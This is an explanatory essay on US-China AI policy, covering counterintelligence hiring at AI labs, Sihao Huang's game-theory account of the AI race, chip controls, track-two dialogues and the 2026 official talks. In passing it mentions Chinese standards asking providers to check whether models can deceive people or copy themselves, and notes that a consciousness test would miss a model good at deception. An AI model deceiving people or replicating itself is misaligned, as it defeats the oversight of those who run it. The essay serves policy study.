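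Anthropic and OpenAI have hired many more people to look for spies. Anthropic recruited 33 employees for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to Ma's *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (2026). OpenAI recruited 22 in 2026, up from nine in 2025. Some of Anthropic's recruits came from US intelligence agencies to fill "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, as Constantin reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026). In a filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that foreign states could pressure employees after they joined.

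These figures measure security hiring, so they cannot show whether Chinese applicants now get fewer offers. A company with better vetting might feel safer hiring them. Two spy cases drew attention in the autumn of 2026. One involved an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device and communicating with a member of the Saudi royal family, and the other involved Nvidia's chief executive. Neither centered on an employee's studies or relatives in China.

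### Reputation

People can lose a job over Chinese ties without breaking a rule or failing a background check.

Huang ran one of the world's most important companies and had regular access to the president, so his fall is a poor guide to what a researcher risks by attending a dialogue in Shanghai. Students and universities face quieter pressure. State legislatures have questioned why American universities keep campuses in China, according to USCET, and many students do not want Chinese government funding because of how it might look to future employers. Boren and Fulbright money is unavailable for the mainland, so a student who refuses Chinese funding may have no other way to pay for a year there.

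## The dispute over engagement and competition

Sihao Huang spent 2022–23 in Beijing on a Schwarzman Scholarship, which private donors fund, and studied Chinese industrial policy while officials there hurried to respond to ChatGPT. By July 2024 he was working on semiconductor policy at RAND, studying for a doctorate at Oxford and helping to run a US–China track-two dialogue on AI.

In a long interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that month, he argued that the United States should restrict China's access to chips and talk with China about AI risk at the same time. In *China goes on the offensive in the chip war*, Huang and Drexel (2023) had already urged Washington to close loopholes in the chip controls and extend them to more of the technology behind advanced chips. Huang was still a doctoral student in June 2026, according to his Oxford politics department page (Oxford DPIR, *Sihao Huang*).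 He appears to have published no later version of the argument.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Huang thinks both countries would prefer to develop AI carefully but may rush anyway, because neither can trust the other to hold back. His example is an autonomous weapon that sometimes kills its own users but reacts in a tenth of a second, while a human needs minutes. If China deploys it, the United States may feel forced to follow, even though both would be better off without it.

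Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The scores below are invented, and they run from 1, the worst result for a country, to 4, the best. The American score comes first.

| | China is careful | China rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China is careful, the United States scores 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If China rushes, the United States scores 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful. The United States therefore scores higher by rushing, whatever China does. China faces the same choice, so both rush and score 2 each, when they would have scored 3 each if both had been careful.

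Huang sees three ways out. One is an American lead so large that there is no race, which he wants the chip controls to achieve. The United States could then take its time without fear of being overtaken.

Another is coordination. The two governments would talk until they saw the risks in the same way, then make commitments that would hold even if the gap closed. They could tie AI to other issues. Suppose a country that rushes loses a trade deal worth 2 points. Rushing now scores 2 against a careful rival and 0 against one that rushes, while being careful scores 3 and 1. But the country loses the deal only if someone catches it. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the expected loss is 1 point, which cancels the gain from rushing. Inspectors have to catch more than half to make being careful the better choice, which is why Huang also wants verification, including through chips.

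The last option is to make losing less frightening. If the winner of a race hands over 1.5 of its 4 points, both countries end up with 2.5. Each country then does better by being careful, whether or not its rival rushes. This depends on a country that might lose believing in advance that the winner will share. Huang suggests that the United States could build credibility by helping poorer countries to use AI now.

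### Would a lead slow anyone down?

Huang's own account of the industry raises a problem for the first way out. He doubts that the average engineer at Google DeepMind wakes up thinking about Baidu or Alibaba, because the company's main rivals are OpenAI and Anthropic. The table works just as well if two American companies replace the two countries, and keeping chips from China doesn't change any of the companies' scores.

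He credits the controls with letting the United States slow down and regulate AI without worrying about being overtaken. Yet he points out that neither the US nor the UK had a comprehensive AI law, while China already had enforceable rules. The controls may have given Washington time, but there is little sign that it used that time to slow its companies down. A supporter could reply that a lead at least keeps the option open, since companies will find it harder to resist regulation by pointing to China if China is far behind. That seems right to me as a matter of politics, but it has not been tested much.

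American advances can also reach China. Huang notes that China can copy any model an American company releases openly, or steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of one it keeps private. Some dangerous biological design tools also need far less compute than a leading chatbot. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accepts that cooperation with China may be unnecessary if the American lead holds, but only with strong export controls and very strong security around model weights.

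Huang, by contrast, imagines a worst case in which a Chinese leader sees the United States about to let AI systems speed up AI research, expects permanent American dominance, and considers a nuclear strike to prevent it. A larger American lead would give that leader more reason for this fear. Huang therefore wants China and many other countries to have a say before anyone lets AI speed up AI research, and a policy of dominance alone would not give them one.

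### The cost in trust

Beijing presents the chip controls as exclusion. In October 2023 it launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which declared that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI. At the United Nations, China complained that a certain developed country was building small clubs around new technology to preserve its hegemony.

Huang agrees that access matters. He says the controls should stop harmful uses and leave China free to run TikTok or recommend products to shoppers, but he admits the line is hard to draw and keeps moving. This puts his remedies in conflict, because a Chinese official who has watched Washington tighten the limits has less reason to believe it would share the benefits of a far more powerful technology. Aid to poorer countries might improve America's reputation there without reassuring Beijing.

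### Huang's estimates against events

In mid-2024 Huang estimated that China was 1.5 to 2 years behind the US. He reasoned that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 in the middle or at the end of 2022, and that several Chinese companies had only just come close to matching it. Measured from GPT-4's public release in March 2023, the gap was closer to 15 months. He thought China was not closing the gap very fast and might struggle to reach the next generation of models without better chips.

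The estimate was soon out of date. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Senate hearing that a comfortable American lead in 2020 had begun to "close significantly" by 2024, according to The Star's *White House adviser calls for US to defend its AI lead* (2025). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said DeepSeek's success had shown that Chinese models were months behind, not years, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*. Both men had policies to promote. Kratsios wanted to export American AI, and Sacks blamed tight Biden-era controls for helping Huawei. But both described the gap as small. Huang had described one narrow path by which China might pull ahead, beginning with a collapse in American AI investment, but China got much closer without such a collapse.

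Huang also thought that China would pass a general AI law "at some point", unless the government feared it would slow development. China has instead kept to narrow rules for particular uses, such as AI agents and companion apps, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026). However, Lawfare reported that a revised Cybersecurity Law brought AI governance into Chinese statute for the first time on 1 January 2026. Huang gave no date, so his forecast could still come true.

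Huang hoped, but did not predict, that China would create a counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. He wanted an authority under a Chinese ministry that could coordinate safety work and deal with the foreign institutes. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Singer and colleagues examine in their Carnegie study, comes closest, but it is a coalition of existing institutions and not a regulator.

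### How track-two dialogues are meant to work

Huang describes several ways a private meeting can influence government policy. Researchers can spread ideas to colleagues who advise their governments, which matters in China because officials have had little capacity to study AI safety themselves. Former officials can work out the details of a proposal and pass it to people still in office. Senior figures can also get to know each other, so they know whom to call in a crisis.

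The longest-running example is a series of talks on AI and security between Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The talks began in October 2019 and have run for 14 rounds, according to CISS (2026). CISS also offers policy advice to Chinese decision-makers. Supporters of engagement see these links to decision-makers as the main reason to talk to such scholars, while a critic could see them as a reason to doubt that the scholars speak freely.

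The dialogue has outlasted the pandemic and several rounds of chip controls, but that doesn't show it changed policy. The clearest evidence that it may have comes from the drafting of China's proposed AI law. Two groups of scholars circulated drafts, and Huang says many of the people involved were talking to American and British researchers in track-two meetings and official channels. One draft would have created a central authority called the China Administration of AI, while the other relied on existing institutions, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). Neither has become law. The scholars were also reading Western policy documents, so they could have picked up the same ideas without a meeting.

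Public statements are easier to find than results. Participants in the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, but they could not require any company to comply. Huang himself warned in 2024 that AI diplomacy was in a honeymoon period and that talks could become hollow unless they turned to specific problems.

This is a drawback of dialogue work for someone choosing a job. A chip analyst can point to a loophole that the government closed, but an organiser of private talks may spend years on relationships that turn out to matter only in an emergency, and may be unable to discuss them. When asked how his own dialogue was going, Huang said only that he hoped to say more one day.

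### How seriously China takes safety

Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI are among those who think Chinese interest in safety is real, and a fair amount of evidence supports this view. A Chinese speaker raised the danger of superintelligence at the UN Security Council in July 2023. A Chinese standards body, TC260, has told AI providers to pay special attention to whether models can deceive people or copy themselves. The Communist Party also has selfish reasons to prevent accidents, which can damage an authoritarian government's legitimacy, as Chernobyl did in the Soviet Union.

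Huang shares much of this view but found the commitment shallow in 2024. Most alignment funding went to stopping models from saying things the party dislikes. The TC260 standards were not directly enforceable, and the binding rules on generative AI covered products offered to the public, not models still in development. A Chinese government think tank had tested for "AI consciousness" by checking whether models appealed for rights or showed hostility to humanity, which would reveal little about a model that was good at deception. He had seen no Chinese policy that sacrificed much growth for safety, though he had seen few elsewhere.

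People who find Tse and Ng's case convincing have good reason to do technical research in China, translate safety work or join an organisation like Concordia AI. Huang's caveats make the work more urgent in one respect, because Chinese regulators already have the staff and legal powers to control models, and someone could persuade them to use those powers against other dangers.

### Different races

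Kyle Chan, the lead author of RAND's *Full Stack*, is associated with the view that China and the United States are running different races. Huang saw some of this in Beijing, where he could pay in a supermarket by looking at a camera. He thought Chinese companies might be better at using AI throughout the economy, even with weaker models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), which covers Shanghai's main AI conference, found that the compute shortage was real but Chinese companies were adapting to it.

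If the two countries want different things, the table exaggerates the conflict, because one can succeed without the other losing. But the evidence that their goals differ is mixed. Huang met engineers in Shenzhen who were anxious to catch up with the United States, and he thought the Chinese government wanted to win. The lesson for analysts is to study how Chinese factories, hospitals and local governments use AI, as well as how many chips Chinese laboratories have.

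### The case for competition

Writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative Washington think tank, David Feith calls compute China's main chokepoint. He argues that the American advantage will last only if the United States and its allies protect it, and that US enforcement has drifted. On this view, the most useful jobs are in export controls and the security of AI companies. Many of these jobs are in government, where close Chinese contacts can be a disadvantage.

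People who see AI as a competition with China still disagree about chip controls. Sacks also wants the United States to win, but he thinks tight controls have pushed other countries towards Chinese suppliers. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) separately objects that controls alone cannot stop China from developing advanced AI.

American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* (2025) argues that China lets foreign companies into its market only until it has taken their technology, then pushes them out. The paper uses this argument against chip sales, but a critic of engagement can extend it to safety talks, where Chinese participants could learn how American companies test and protect their models while changing nothing at home.

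The strength of this objection depends on what people share. The United States loses little if a Chinese laboratory learns how to spot a deceptive model, and gains if the laboratory uses the method. It could lose a great deal by revealing how a company protects its model weights. Some alignment research also makes models more useful, so safe and risky topics can't always be separated. Organisers of dialogues therefore need enough technical knowledge to judge what is safe to discuss. Huang's answer to the objection is a trade in which each side promises more safety work in return for more from the other.

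### The official talks of 2026

In September 2026 the two governments took up part of this agenda. They held a first discussion of AI within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States later that month, he and President Trump agreed to a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communication about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

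Beijing accepted the agreement while many chip controls were still in force, which is some evidence against the fear that the controls would make cooperation impossible. It commits neither country to slow down, accept inspections or share benefits. Its connection to trade resembles Huang's idea of linking AI to other issues, but also means that a tariff dispute could disrupt safety talks.

As the visit ended, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argued for regular contact. A hotline is of limited use if the people at each end have never spoken, and years of track-two meetings could help with that. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either country should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents with its models. But public statements left open who would staff the channel and what would happen after a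 warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The next round of talks was still pending on 17 November, and there seem to have been no reports by early December that it took place.
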